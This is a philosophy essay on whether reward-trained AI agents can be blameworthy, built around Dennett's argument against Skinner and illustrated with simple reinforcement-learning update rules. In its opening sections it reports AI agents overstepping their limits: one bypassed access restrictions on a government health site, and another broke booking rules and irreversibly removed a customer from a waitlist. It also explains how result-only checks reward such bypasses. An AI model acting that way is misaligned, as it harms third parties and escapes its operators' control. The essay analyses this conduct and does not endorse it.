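# Whether AI systems shaped by reward can be responsible for what they do

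## What responsibility means and how AI systems are trained

Moral responsibility is the relation between a person and their conduct that makes it proper to praise or blame them for it. Philosophers have mostly studied it in humans, and for a long time mostly as part of the debate about free will. Responsibility is now also a question for AI agents, which companies build to carry out tasks over many steps by browsing websites, running programs and sending messages. Companies train these agents partly by reward, using a procedure that scores what the system does and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The American psychologist B. F. Skinner changed the behaviour of rats and pigeons in much the same way, and thought that human behaviour had the same kind of explanation. In *Brainstorms*, Daniel Dennett (1978) took Skinner to be claiming that people are therefore not responsible agents,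 and argued against him that what people do also depends on their beliefs and desires. If beliefs and desires are what make people responsible, it matters a good deal whether AI systems have anything like them.

In June 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, had an agent search the internet for health statistics and figures on Australian government spending on medicines. According to BusinessToday's *OpenAI AI agent bypassed restrictions on Australian government health website*, the agent bypassed a restriction and opened files that were not public. Nobody had asked it to do this. The files held aggregate statistics and internal file names, and the authorities have found no evidence that the agent reached patient records. OpenAI informed Services Australia, the government agency concerned, on 10 September, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticised the delay. OpenAI trains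 such agents partly by reward, but that alone does not show that reward taught this one to bypass restrictions.

Some commentators think it is a mistake even to ask whether the agent is to blame. Crooked Timber's *If a chatbot prompt like ‘find Australian medicine statistics’ results in a website breach* (2026) compares the incident with the telephone outages that left many Australians unable to reach the emergency number. Everyone held the telephone companies, not their computers, responsible for the outages. The essay concludes that either the person who typed the prompt or the company that made the program must answer for a breach.

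Yet people do blame machines, and did so before the present systems existed. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) reviews an experiment that used stories based on publicised AI failures. When a story described a moral violation, participants attributed more wrongness to the AI, but no more to the organisation, programmers or users behind it. In another experiment, participants blamed a human, a group and a robot run by AI roughly equally. *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that predates today's agents by many years, offers some reasons why people blame computers. The computer is often the nearest cause of the harm, and it often does a job that a responsible human used to do. None of this shows whether the blame is deserved. Some of the disagreement arises because people use the word "responsible" in at least four senses.

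### Four senses of responsibility

Something is causally responsible for an outcome if it brought the outcome about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* distinguishes this from blame with the example of a person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect. The person caused the explosion but may not deserve blame for it. The Australian agent was causally responsible for opening the files because its requests opened them, just as a storm is causally responsible for a tree it blows down.

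A person is answerable for an action when it is fitting to demand that they justify it. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) describe the head of a research group who hands her professional correspondence to an AI agent, which drafts replies and declines requests at a rate of dozens of items an hour. If the agent sends a journalist something confidential, then on their view she owes an explanation whether or not she was at fault, because she had the opportunity to take precautions beforehand. If her explanation is good, she has given the answer she owed, and nobody has grounds to resent her.

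To be blameworthy is to be a fitting target of resentment, indignation or deserved sanction. In a 1962 essay that still influences much of the field, the British philosopher P. F. Strawson compared someone who injures you by accident with someone who does you the same injury out of contempt. You are equally hurt, but only the contemptuous person merits full resentment. Strawson held that resentment responds to the attitude towards you that the act reveals. Anyone applying his account to an AI agent therefore has to say whether the agent has attitudes that its acts could reveal.

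Liability is a legal duty to bear the cost of a harm, with or without fault. For example, Crooked Timber argues that if nobody can work out whether the user or the AI company was at fault for a breach, the law should make both liable for the full loss and let them divide the cost between themselves. Makers of some ordinary products are already strictly liable, which means the injured party does not have to prove fault. Much of the present political pressure concerns liability. *Who should be held responsible when AI goes rogue?*, by the reporter David McCabe, describes an unlikely coalition that wants AI companies to be legally responsible when their systems break into other people's computers. A person can fully agree with the coalition without having an opinion on whether an AI system is blameworthy for anything.

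### Control and knowledge

Blameworthiness is the most demanding kind of responsibility. Philosophers usually hold that a person must meet both a control condition and a knowledge condition to be blameworthy. The control condition concerns whether the person acted with enough freedom, and someone who acts under hypnosis fails it. The knowledge condition concerns whether the person was aware of what they were doing, and it has proved harder to define than philosophers once assumed.

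The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) describes a case in which John presses a button on a wall and starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on. She falls and breaks her arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he seems blameless. On the fullest version of the epistemic condition, he would be blameworthy only if he was aware of what he was doing, its moral significance, its possible consequences and an alternative open to him. Not everyone accepts all four requirements. Ignorance also does not always excuse. If John had thrown away the operating booklet unread, or overlooked a warning sign above the button, most philosophers would say that his mistake no longer fully excuses him.

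The knowledge condition may not require knowledge in the strict sense. The philosopher Gideon Rosen imagines a man who sets out to poison his wife with arsenic from a chemist notorious for selling sugar under that label. This time the powder really is arsenic. The man has no good reason to trust the chemist, so he does not know that he is putting arsenic in her tea, but he believes it and is as blameworthy as if he had known, so belief seems to be enough. Philosophers disagree about whether the belief must be before the person's mind at the time, since a babysitter who forgets about a child's allergy and serves the wrong food still seems to be at fault. For the Australian agent, the question is whether it believed that the files were closed to it, and the answer will depend partly on what sort of thing training produces.

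### How reward trains an AI system

The idea behind training by reward is older than computers. In the 1890s the American psychologist Edward Thorndike shut hungry cats in boxes that they could open by pulling a loop or stepping on a pedal. The cats scrambled about until something worked, and over many trials they got out faster. Thorndike generalised this into the law of effect, which says that an animal becomes more likely to repeat a response in the same situation if satisfaction follows it, and less likely if discomfort does. Shaping, in the broad sense, means changing behaviour by strengthening whatever came before a reward.

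Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains by reward, works the same way. The reward is a number that scores what the system has done, and the definition doesn't require it to feel good. The reward changes the policy, the rule that maps the system's inputs to its actions. Modern systems store the policy in the weights of a neural network, rather than as a rule someone wrote down. The weights are adjustable numbers that determine how the network turns an input into an output, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them. After each batch of attempts, the training procedure alters the weights slightly so that the actions that led to high reward become more likely. Developers normally leave the weights unchanged when training ends, so an agent working for a customer is usually acting on a policy shaped by past rewards, without receiving new ones.

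*How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues, 2026) calls reinforcement learning behaviourist in its formal structure, because the theory covers inputs, actions and rewards but leaves out inner organisation. The parallel with Skinner is fair as a description of the theory, but a network trained this way may still have inner organisation worth describing. Reward strengthens whatever in the network produced the successful action, and the theory does not specify what that was.

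Developers train a language model on human writing before they train it with reward. A language model is a network that produces text, and today's AI agents are mostly language models with software tools attached. In the first stage, called pretraining, the network is given an enormous quantity of human writing and predicts, piece by piece, what comes next. After each prediction, the training procedure compares it with the actual text and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the error. The pretrained network can continue almost any kind of document, including the many in which people explain what they want and why they acted. It therefore starts the reward stage with habits picked up from human writing, whereas Thorndike's cats came to the box with the instincts of their species.

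The language model is then trained on human preferences. People read pairs of answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer. Most commonly, a second network learns from these choices to predict which answers people will like, and its predictions serve as the reward for the language model. This can make the model more polite and useful. But the reward is based on what raters approve of, and they can approve of an answer that is confident and wrong.

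More recently, developers have added training on tasks that a computer can check. A mathematics problem has a known answer, and a program either passes a set of tests or fails them. Developers can set similar tasks for agents, such as finding a figure, and compare the agent's reply with the correct one. No human has to read each attempt, so a system can make a vast number of them. However, the check may cover only the result. If an agent finds the figure by bypassing a barrier, and nothing in the check penalises that, the agent gets the same reward as it would for finding the figure honestly, and training reinforces the bypass just as strongly.

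Similar cases have begun to appear outside laboratories. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber-security and signals-intelligence agency, drew attention to an AI assistant that reserved gym classes further ahead than the booking rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list, which its user had not explicitly approved and which it could not undo. The agency warns that agents may find loopholes that technically achieve an objective. An agent's use of a loophole does not prove that reward was the cause, since a loosely worded instruction could have the same result. AI systems can also behave badly without using a loophole. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* recounts that New York City's MyCity chatbot told business owners they could legally take a cut of their workers' tips, although nobody at City Hall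 had written code telling it to give that answer.

### Mediating states

A mediating state is a belief, desire, intention or similar state that stands between what someone or something takes in and what it does, and that explains the behaviour as reasonable. For example, a woman might be on the uptown bus because she wants to get to a certain shop and believes that it is uptown. Her desire and belief explain why boarding that bus is the sensible thing to do. The example is adapted from Dennett.

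Not every process inside a creature is a mediating state. When a doctor taps a patient's knee, the nerves are active before the leg kicks, but none of that activity gives the patient a reason to kick. An explanation can also seem to cite an inner state but explain nothing. Dennett gives the example of explaining Tom's journey by a special affinity for uptown buses, which only restates the fact that he is on one. A belief and a desire explain more because they imply what would happen in other circumstances. If a woman who takes the bus uptown to a shop hears that it has moved downtown, she will take a different bus, although nobody has ever rewarded her for taking it.

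People easily talk about machines in the same way. OpenAI explained that its models had been "trying" to obtain answers, which implies that they had an aim. Dennett observed that one can predict a chess program's moves quite well by asking what it wants and what it believes about its opponent, without taking seriously the claim that it really has beliefs. So the usefulness of such talk does not by itself establish that an AI system has mediating states. Philosophers disagree about whether further evidence could establish this, partly because they disagree about what having a belief amounts to.

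### Three questions that people run together

Arguments about cases like the Australian one tend to mix up three questions: how the system came to behave as it does, what now happens between its inputs and its actions, and what others may appropriately do to it or demand of it in response. Someone who says "it was only trained to do that" has answered the first question, and often means to settle the other two as well.

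A history of rewards does not by itself show whether someone acts from habit or from knowledge of what the action will bring. Suppose a woman first took the uptown bus by chance, enjoyed a shop on its route, and then took the bus more and more often. The law of effect, which says that rewarded actions become more frequent, describes her history well. She may now ride out of habit, and board the same bus even on a day when she means to visit her sister downtown. Or she may have learned where the shop is, and change her route as soon as it moves. To find out which is true, we have to look at what she does when circumstances change, or at what is going on in her head.

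Knowing what goes on inside an agent is not enough to decide how to treat it either. Very young children have beliefs and desires, but people generally think they don't meet the conditions for moral responsibility. A company may have to pay for damage its product does even though the product has no mental states, and a developer may retrain or switch off a dangerous system for safety without supposing that it deserves this treatment. If the system is not blameworthy, some person may be, or the harm may fall into what philosophers call a responsibility gap, where someone seems to be responsible although nobody meets the conditions.

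Even for human beings, philosophers dispute whether the way a person's desires or character were formed should affect how we treat the person. Many doubt that people are fully responsible for acting on desires they acquired through indoctrination or brainwashing. Others, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups as attributionists, hold that people can deserve blame for conduct that expresses their own judgments, however badly their character was formed.

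## Dennett's argument against Skinner

In *Beyond Freedom and Dignity* (1971), Skinner held that people act as they do because of what followed similar actions in the past, and that it is a mistake to explain their behaviour by what they believe, want or intend. He wanted to do away with "autonomous man", an inner person who supposedly decides what the outer one will do. He wrote that when we change someone's mind, we really change "a probability of action".

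Skinner never laid out an argument that people are not morally responsible, so in *Skinner Skinned* Dennett (1978) assembled one from his remarks and then attacked it. The result may be a little unfair to Skinner. Dennett has him claiming that behavioural science proves that people are not responsible, but Skinner wrote in his own book that nobody could prove either the traditional view of a person or the scientific one, though he expected the evidence to shift towards the scientific view.

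### Why Skinner distrusted beliefs and desires

Skinner complained at various times that beliefs and desires are private, invisible and hidden inside the person, and that we can only infer them. Dennett doubts that any of these was his real objection, because Skinner also accepted that scientists often study things they cannot see, and that the skin is not an especially important boundary. He even expected physiologists to discover one day what happens between a stimulus and a response. *Intentional Behaviorism Revisited* (Foxall, 2008) makes a similar point about radical behaviourism, Skinner's name for his own position. Radical behaviourists do not object to processes inside the head, but they avoid explaining behaviour by a belief or desire with a particular content, such as the belief that a shop is uptown.

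Content matters a good deal for blame. Foxall uses the example of Oedipus, who intentionally married Jocasta but did not intentionally marry his mother, because he did not know they were the same person. To explain why he is less to blame than a man who knew, we have to mention what he believed, which a list of events and their consequences leaves out.

Dennett thinks Skinner's best objection concerned the little man in the head. Skinner described a television cartoon showing what happens when someone pricks a finger. Electricity flashed up the nerves to a screen in the brain, where a little man woke up, saw the flashes and pulled a lever to move the finger away. The cartoon explains nothing, since we would need another cartoon to explain the little man. Dennett argues that explanations by belief and desire have a similar limitation, because they assume the person is intelligent enough to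 put the belief and the desire together. Suppose you ask the designer of a chess computer how it worked out that it should move its knight, and he says it recognised that its opponent could not counterattack without losing a rook. His answer explains why the move was sensible, but not how anyone built a machine that could recognise anything.

Dennett agrees with Skinner that psychology cannot stop at beliefs and desires, but not that it therefore has to drop them. Geneticists worked successfully with genes for years before anyone knew what genes were, and psychologists can do the same with beliefs while they look for the mechanism. Finding the mechanism need not show that the beliefs were never there, just as explaining a computer's multiplication down to the last switch does not show that the computer isn't multiplying. Skinner's experiments also do not depend on his rejecting beliefs. Smith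 argues in *Neo-Skinnerian Psychology* that the research programme can do without the claim, which he finds implausible, that "the appeal to mind explains nothing at all".

### The argument in five steps

Dennett does not number his premises, but his case comes to something like this:

1. A being can act responsibly only if it truly has beliefs, desires and intentions.
2. If a simple enough conditioning explanation accounts for what a being does, then it is false that the being did it because of its beliefs and desires.
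3. So a being whose whole behaviour had an explanation of this kind would not be responsible for anything it did.
4. Skinner has such explanations for some of the things pigeons do, but he has none for deliberate human action.
5. So Skinner has not shown that people are not responsible.

Dennett argues that people would not be responsible if simple conditioning explained everything they did. He denies that it does, though he allows that it conceivably could have. He also does not claim to have proved that people are responsible. He writes that if people have beliefs and desires, there is "at least some hope" of keeping the idea of human dignity, which leaves room for further conditions. Applied to AI, premise 1 rules out blaming a system that has no beliefs or desires, but the argument leaves open whether a system that has them is blameworthy, and it does not affect liability in either case.

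Dennett gives little argument for premise 1. He says that if people never truly wanted or believed anything, surely they could not act responsibly or know right from wrong. The knowledge condition supports this claim, because someone with no beliefs would not be aware of what they were doing. I find premise 2 the hardest to accept as it stands, since it is not obvious why it should matter whether an explanation is simple.

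### The wasp and the pigeon

For Dennett, an unmasking explanation is one so simple that it shows apparently intelligent behaviour not to be intelligent. His first example comes from the writer Dean Wooldridge's description of how a wasp called Sphex provides for its young. The wasp paralyses a cricket with a sting, drags it to the mouth of her burrow and leaves it there while she looks around inside. Then she comes out and drags the cricket in. She seems to be making sure that the burrow is safe. But if someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. Wooldridge reports that this happened forty times on one occasion. If the wasp wanted to know whether the burrow was safe, she would have no reason to keep looking once she had found out. She inherits this routine rather than learning it through training, so conditioning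 is only one way to explain why behaviour is less intelligent than it looks.

Dennett takes the pigeon example from Skinner, who had students watch him condition a pigeon to turn in a clockwise circle and then asked them to describe what they had seen. They said that the pigeon expected food, hoped for it and noticed various things. Skinner replied that they had observed nothing of the kind, and that he had a simpler explanation. Dennett accepts that this explanation showed the pigeon to be less intelligent than it seemed, but thinks Skinner drew the wrong lesson from it. Having an explanation was not enough to show that the students were mistaken. If Skinner had given them hundreds of pages on complex mechanisms inside the bird, they would probably have decided that it was smart after all.

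Dennett may concede too much about the pigeon. As with the woman on the uptown bus, we can't tell from its history of rewards whether it now acts from habit or has learned that turning brings food. If it has learned this, the students' word "expected" was a fair description. The wasp is a better example because we can see what she does when the circumstances change.

### The hold-up

Dennett adapts a case from Skinner and argues that it is much harder for Skinner to explain than the pigeon. Someone points a gun at you and demands your wallet, and you hand it over. This has never happened to you before, so nobody can have rewarded you for doing the right thing. If anyone has threatened you before, the response that worked was probably an apology, but you do not apologise to the robber. You hand over the wallet because you believe that he will hurt you unless you do what he wants, and you don't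 want to be hurt.

Skinner would have to say that handing over the wallet belongs to some general type of behaviour that has been rewarded in your past. But you have had no training in giving wallets to men with guns or emptying your pockets for women with bombs. Skinner can insist that some earlier experience must have been similar, but he has no record of it and cannot say what the relevant similarity is. Dennett compares this to the doctor in Molière's play who explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-producing power. Skinner is inventing whatever history he needs, which is what he accused his opponents of doing with mental states.

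Dennett says he would change his mind if people handed over their wallets to a robber only after someone had conditioned them to, and still did so when the robber had shown them that his gun was empty or had a policeman on either side of him. Skinner would then have unmasked human beings, and we would have to agree that we had no freedom or dignity.

The passage contains two different tests. The first, novelty, is whether a being does the sensible thing in a situation it has not been trained for. The second, sensitivity to changed facts, is whether it stops when the facts that made the action sensible no longer hold. A bank clerk who has rehearsed robberies many times shows no novelty when she hands over the money, but she may well press the alarm instead if she sees that the gun is a toy. Conversely, an AI system might cope with many threats that were absent from its training, because they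 resemble the ones it was trained on, but keep giving in after the threat has gone.

People sometimes fail each of these tests. During a power cut, people who know the electricity is off still flick the light switch, and nobody concludes that they have no beliefs about electricity. A robbery victim may keep handing over money because they are too frightened to notice that the gun is empty, but failing to take in a new fact is different from taking it in and being unmoved. A single failure therefore proves little, but the evidence against the wasp is stronger because she fails forty times in a row, in the one activity that made her look thoughtful.

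The linguist Noam Chomsky had also separated Skinner's experiments from his speculations about people, in a review available on chomsky.info (1971). Dennett's examples help explain why the separation matters. Skinner controlled what happened to his pigeons and knew what he had rewarded, but he mostly had to guess what people had been rewarded for.

### Two chess programs left on overnight

One might reply that Skinner's ignorance of people's histories is only a practical problem, and that a complete record of what had happened to you might explain why you gave up the wallet. Dennett answers with a story about chess programs that learn by something like reward.

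The kind of chess program Dennett has in mind judges a position with a formula. The formula might score the value of the pieces, the safety of the king and the control of the centre, multiply each score by a weighting for how much it counts, and add up the results. The program adjusts its own weightings according to how well they have worked in earlier games. Dennett sets two such programs to play each other all night, with nobody recording the games, and in the morning finds that both have greatly improved.

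In principle, you could calculate what the programs have become if you knew exactly how each one started, how many games they had time for, and that nothing random had happened and nothing had broken down. Or you could take the computers apart. Dennett supposes that neither is practical. You can still predict the programs' moves about as well as you could predict the moves of a strong player who has just arrived in town. You assume that the program knows the rules and wants to win, look for its best move, and expect it to make that one.

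Skinner has lost the record of past rewards that his method depends on. He could say that he doesn't know what the programs will do. Or he could look for the best move like everyone else, predict it, and then say that the program must have been rewarded during the night for something similar. Dennett thinks Skinner explains human behaviour in this second way. A program could have learned to protect its king from many different nights of chess. Those nights are alike in that the program learned this from them, so describing what they have in common already means talking about what it has learned.

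The story shows that you can sometimes predict a learner from what it seems to know and want, without knowing anything about its training. Reward still mattered, since it produced everything that the programs gained overnight. The story does not show that the programs really have beliefs, and Dennett says we need not assume that they do in order to predict them.

The prediction also depends on the training having gone well. Two programs that play only each other might learn to exploit each other's weaknesses, and then make moves against a human that no good player would expect. Similarly, suppose an AI agent's training rewarded it for producing a requested figure by any method. If you assume that the agent wants to find the figure by permitted means, you will sometimes predict its behavior wrongly. Its developers are in a better position than the people in Dennett's story, because they have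 the finished weights and may have records of the training, but they still have to work out what the network learned.

Foxall is more sympathetic to Skinner than Dennett is, but he reaches a similar view about lost learning histories. He grants that radical behaviourists can predict and influence behaviour, even outside the laboratory, and that some history of learning precedes all the behaviour they study. When nobody can recover that history, though, he thinks it is unscientific to assume that it would explain the data. Psychologists then need to talk about beliefs and desires, as Foxall observes many self-described radical behaviourists already do.

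### Place's defence of Skinner

In *Skinner Re-skinned*, the philosopher Ullin Place (1987) argues that Skinner's analysis can survive Dennett's attack. He thinks Skinner's real objection to beliefs and desires was that they are dispositions, which are tendencies to do something under certain conditions, as a brittle glass tends to break when someone drops it. According to Place, the complaint about the sleep-producing power of opium and the complaint that belief explanations presuppose intelligence both object to explaining things by dispositions. But every causal explanation relies on dispositions somewhere. If so, these complaints give no good reason to avoid explaining behavior by beliefs and desires, and Dennett was wrong to endorse even one of them.

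Place then offers a narrower objection. In his later work, Skinner distinguished behaviour that consequences have shaped directly from behaviour that follows a rule, meaning a statement of what will happen if you do something. If you learn to work a coffee machine by pressing buttons until coffee comes out, consequences have shaped your behaviour, but if you read the instructions, you are following a rule. Place thinks it is a mistake to explain the first kind of behaviour in language that fits only the second, for example by saying that the pigeon turns because it has worked out that turning is rewarded. He doesn't object to using such language about someone who has read the instructions.

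This gives Skinner a better answer to the hold-up. By saying "Your money or your life", the robber tells you what will happen if you do or don't hand over your wallet, so a defender of Skinner no longer needs to invent an earlier robbery. Place valued the idea of a rule partly because it suggested how a speaker could tell a listener about consequences the listener had never experienced. But the listener has to understand the words, and someone who understands the robber and acts on what he says has something that looks very much like a belief. Elsewhere, Place treats human beliefs as things we can put into sentences, and links those sentences to Skinner's rules. Place's defence may save Skinner's way of analysing behaviour, but it does not restore the conclusion that people are not responsible.

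Dennett answered in *Skinner Placed* (1987), and Place wrote a further reply. By Place's account, they largely agreed about what was wrong with Skinner's reasons. They still disagreed about what explanation by beliefs and desires involves, and about whether science ever has to reject it. Place believed that if he was right, Skinner's analysis survived largely intact and only the reasons for it were in danger, but if Dennett was right, there was no room for the analysis either.

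### A machine that only looks things up

Dennett says that an explanation unmasks because it is simple. But simplicity might matter only as a sign that the being has no beliefs or desires. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that helps to separate these two possibilities.

Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, asks us to consider every conversation that people could type in an hour. There are finitely many, since a person can type only so much in that time. A large team of programmers picks out all the conversations in which one party's replies are sensible, and stores them in a machine. When you type a remark, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second line. When you type something else, it finds the conversations that begin with those three lines and prints the fourth line from one of them. Whatever you say, you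 get a sensible reply. Block says the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", since any clever pun it makes was thought of by one of the programmers.

Nobody could build this machine. Even with only a thousand possible remarks at each turn, thirty turns would allow 10^90 different sequences, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Block needs the machine to be possible only in principle, because he is asking what intelligence consists in.

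It is hard to say whether the machine has a simple explanation. Its method takes a few sentences to describe, but a full account of why it gave one reply rather than another would include an unimaginably long list of stored conversations. Dennett supposed that Skinner's students would still have thought the pigeon smart if Skinner had given them hundreds of pages of complex mechanism. I doubt hundreds of pages of stored conversations would have had the same effect.

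 The length of an explanation matters less than what the mechanism does.

Short explanations do not always unmask the behaviour they explain, either. A navigation program's method for finding the quickest route fits on a page or two, yet the program finds another way round when a road closes. The method's being short is no reason to deny that the program takes the closure into account, even if you doubt that it believes anything. Simplicity therefore seems to matter as evidence. Simple mechanisms often produce rigid behaviour, and we can tell from the wasp's rigidity that she had no wish to find out about her burrow.

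The absence of beliefs and desires bears more directly on responsibility. Suppose that Block's machine prints a cruel insult. On Strawson's account, resentment responds to the attitude that an act reveals, and the machine has only found a matching line and printed the next one. If anybody was cruel, it was the programmer who put the insult in. The comparison with present AI systems fails here, because nobody at New York's City Hall had written the MyCity chatbot's advice about tips, so there was no author to resent.

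One objection to Block is that, by his argument, any machine's intelligence would really belong to its makers. He replies that a machine that can learn and solve problems itself would have its own intelligence, just as a child's intelligence belongs to the child however much the parents did to produce it. A system trained by reward is closer to such a machine than to a list of stored replies. But Block admits that he cannot say much about what the machine with stored replies lacks. He calls it a kind of "richness" in how a system processes information, and suggests that it may have to do with applying general principles. This description excludes the stored list, but it is too vague to settle whether a particular neural network qualifies.

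Another objection is that Block has changed the meaning of "intelligent", since we normally judge intelligence by what someone says and does. He answers with the story of Jones, who plays two grandmasters at once and matches both by copying each one's moves on the other board. Once we know how Jones does it, we no longer take the games as evidence that he is good at chess, and we reach that conclusion without redefining "intelligent".

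The machine is also a problem for the two tests from the hold-up. Block argues that programmers could in principle list every possible pattern of input to a robot's senses, with a suitable movement for each. The robot would pass both tests, since it would surrender its wallet at its first robbery and keep it when it saw that the gun was empty, but on Block's view it would have no thoughts. The tests are still useful in practice. A complete list is physically impossible, so any real system that copes with many new situations and changed facts must be doing something other than looking up stored answers. We cannot tell from the tests whether this amounts to having beliefs.

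### Two readings of "no beliefs or desires in between"

Dennett did not think that beliefs and desires had to be inner things that come between what happens to a person and what the person does, though they have sounded that way so far. He says that a designer who explains a chess computer's move by its reasons is not claiming that the machine contains any extra, hidden processes. So an explanation by beliefs and desires need not mention inner events. It is then unclear what it would mean for conditioning to explain behaviour without beliefs and desires.

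Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, explains the theory behind this. Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting what a chess computer will do. You can use the laws of physics and the state of its parts, which would take far too long. You can use what you know about the program's design. Or you can work out what it would be rational to do, given the information the computer has. In this last method, called the intentional stance, you assume that the system acts rationally on beliefs and desires. Dennett calls anything you can reliably predict this way an intentional system, and leaves aside whether it "really" has beliefs.

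Predicting what a system will do from its beliefs and desires assumes little about how it works inside. Stich illustrates this with two robots that Dennett invented, Ruth and Sally, which both behave like a woman called Mary. Ruth's inner processes match Mary's as closely as you like, while Sally computes the same actions in a quite different way. Sally may be slower than Mary or make different mistakes, but you can predict her actions from Mary's beliefs and desires as well as you can predict Ruth's.

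This gives us the pattern reading, the view that to have beliefs and desires is to behave in ways best predicted by attributing them. In early work that Stich quotes, Dennett called beliefs "idealized fictions", but by *Real Patterns* (1991) he was readier to call them real. He argued that a pattern in some data is real if the data can be described in less space than it takes to list every item. You could describe a chessboard by giving the colour of all 64 squares, or you could say that the colours alternate and which corner is dark. If two squares were painted wrongly, it would still be shorter to give the pattern and mention the exceptions. Beliefs are patterns of this sort in what people do, and someone who refused to use them would miss predictions that everyone else can make. Dennett accepted that two observers might find different patterns in the same person, with no further fact to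 decide which patterns were the real beliefs.

The structural reading is the view that having beliefs and desires requires inner representations that cause the behaviour. Block's machine is a problem for anyone who rejects this view, because its behaviour fits the pattern perfectly, yet there seems to be no thinking behind it. Some of what Dennett says in *Skinner Skinned* also sounds structural. He suggests that psychologists might speak of a "belief store" until they find the mechanism that does its job, and he describes learning as storing information. But he does not say that the store must contain a separate item for each belief, and Stich reports that Dennett thought this unlikely for people and animals.

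The pattern reading helps anyone who wants to protect human responsibility from brain science. On some theories, believing that snow is white requires being in one particular type of brain state or running one particular program. Scientists might discover that people who seem to share the belief have no such state or program in common. Stich points out that on these theories we would then have to conclude that there is no such thing as believing that snow is white. On Dennett's theory the discovery would not matter, because people would still be just as predictable.

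On the pattern reading, a discovery about a mechanism can still unmask behaviour, as it does with the wasp. As Stich puts it, the mechanism must be the sort that produces behaviour we can generally predict from the intentional stance. The wasp's does not, because it sends her back into the burrow when a creature that wanted to know if it was safe would stay outside. An explanation unmasks by showing that the behaviour would not match such predictions in circumstances we had not yet looked at.

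The two readings give different results for an AI system whose behaviour is entirely due to reward. On the pattern reading, the system has beliefs and desires as long as it handles new situations sensibly and adjusts when the facts change. On the structural reading, conditioning might have produced that behaviour without beliefs and desires. Two systems could behave in the same way even though only one of them represents the facts and acts on them, and we would have to look inside to tell which one does.

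Philosophers still disagree about which reading is right. In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Pelczar argues against the view that internal wiring matters, which he describes as dominant. He restates Block's example with a spreadsheet in place of a brain. At each moment, a computer finds the state of your senses in one column and sends the matching movement from the next column to your muscles. A third column gives the number of the sheet to open next. Your body would behave just as it does now. Block would say that nobody was thinking, but Pelczar holds that a system's cognitive properties depend on how its outputs depend on its inputs, whatever lies between. This is close to the pattern reading, although Pelczar considers the brain's inputs and outputs, while Dennett considers what the whole creature does. Pelczar's view makes it relatively easy for a machine to qualify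 as having a mind, but he does not think we can yet judge that existing language models qualify.

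## How reward can shape behaviour with or without beliefs and goals

Whichever reading of belief is right, we need to know what reward does to a system before we can say whether a system shaped by it can have beliefs. The basic rules for learning from reward are short and contain no terms for beliefs, desires or intentions, but the systems they produce may still have them.

### Two rules for learning from reward

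The simplest rule keeps an estimate of how good each action is, and corrects the estimate whenever the system takes the action and gets a reward:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Q is the stored value of an action in a given situation, and r is the reward that followed it. The difference, r − Q, is the error in the stored value. The learning rate, α, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the error to correct, and the arrow means the new value replaces the old one. If the stored value of pressing a lever is 4, the reward is 10 and α is 0.1, the new value is 4.6. A system that always takes the action with the highest stored value will now press the lever if every other action has a stored value below 4.6.

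A language model can produce far too many different replies for anyone to store a value for each. Developers can instead use a rule that changes the policy directly. In its basic form, the policy-gradient rule is:

Δθ = α(R − b)∇log π(a|s)

Here θ is the set of weights in the network, and Δθ is the change the rule makes to them. The input is s, the action the system took is a, and π(a|s) is the probability the policy gave to that action. The term ∇log π(a|s) contains one number for each weight, which measures how changing that weight would affect the logarithm of the probability. R is the total reward for the attempt, and b is a baseline, often the average reward on similar attempts. The weights move in the direction that makes the action more likely if the attempt did better than the baseline, and in the opposite direction if it did worse.

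Suppose an agent looking for a figure bypasses a barrier on 20% of its attempts. The bypass always works and earns a reward of 1, while the permitted route always fails and earns nothing, so the average reward is 0.2. If the policy has one adjustable weight and a learning rate of 0.5, a single successful bypass raises the probability that the agent bypasses the barrier again from 20% to about 26%.

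Neither rule contains a variable for what the system intends. In the example, R is 1 whether the agent got past the barrier on purpose or by following a stray link. Collins (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes reinforcers as a simple type of information about how good or bad something is, which does not include why anyone did it. But the policy-gradient rule adjusts every weight that affected the action's probability, so if something in the network works like an intention, the rule can strengthen it.

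The policy also need not represent the reward. The training procedure uses R to change the weights, but π(a|s) depends only on the input and the weights. Similarly, natural selection shaped the wings of birds, but nothing in a wing represents having offspring. A network could learn to represent what its trainers reward if that helped it get more reward, but the training procedure does not require it to.

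It is risky to infer a system's goals from its reward. Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, calls the reward function, which assigns rewards to outcomes, the agent's "North Star", and says that it establishes what the agent seeks for its own sake. If the function rewards cheese and not grapes, an agent that knows exactly how much reward each action will bring and makes no mistakes can only choose cheese. That may be right about such an ideal agent, but a real network might have learned to approach yellow things because the cheese in training was yellow, and it would then approach a lemon even though nobody had ever rewarded it for doing so.

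### The hold-up in numbers

Dennett's robbery victim hands over the wallet because of what the robber will do otherwise. A machine could learn to hand over a wallet from stored values alone, but it would differ from the victim. Suppose that handing over the wallet brings a reward of −5, and refusing brings −100 if the gun is loaded. A model-free learner, which chooses actions by their stored values, has been through enough robberies to store the right ones, −5 for handing over the wallet and −100 for refusing. It cannot tell a loaded gun from an empty one.

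If all the robbers now start carrying empty guns, refusing becomes safe, but the learner goes on handing over its wallet because −5 is better than −100. The stored value of refusing changes only when the learner refuses, and it never does. If somebody forces it to refuse, r is 0, and with α at 0.1 each update moves the stored value a tenth of the way to 0. The value is about −35 after ten forced refusals and about −12 after twenty. It first rises above −5 after the 29th, when it reaches about −4.7 (100 × 0.9^29 is about 4.7), and the learner then starts to refuse unforced. If the learner instead refused at random in one robbery out of a hundred, this would take about 2,900 robberies.

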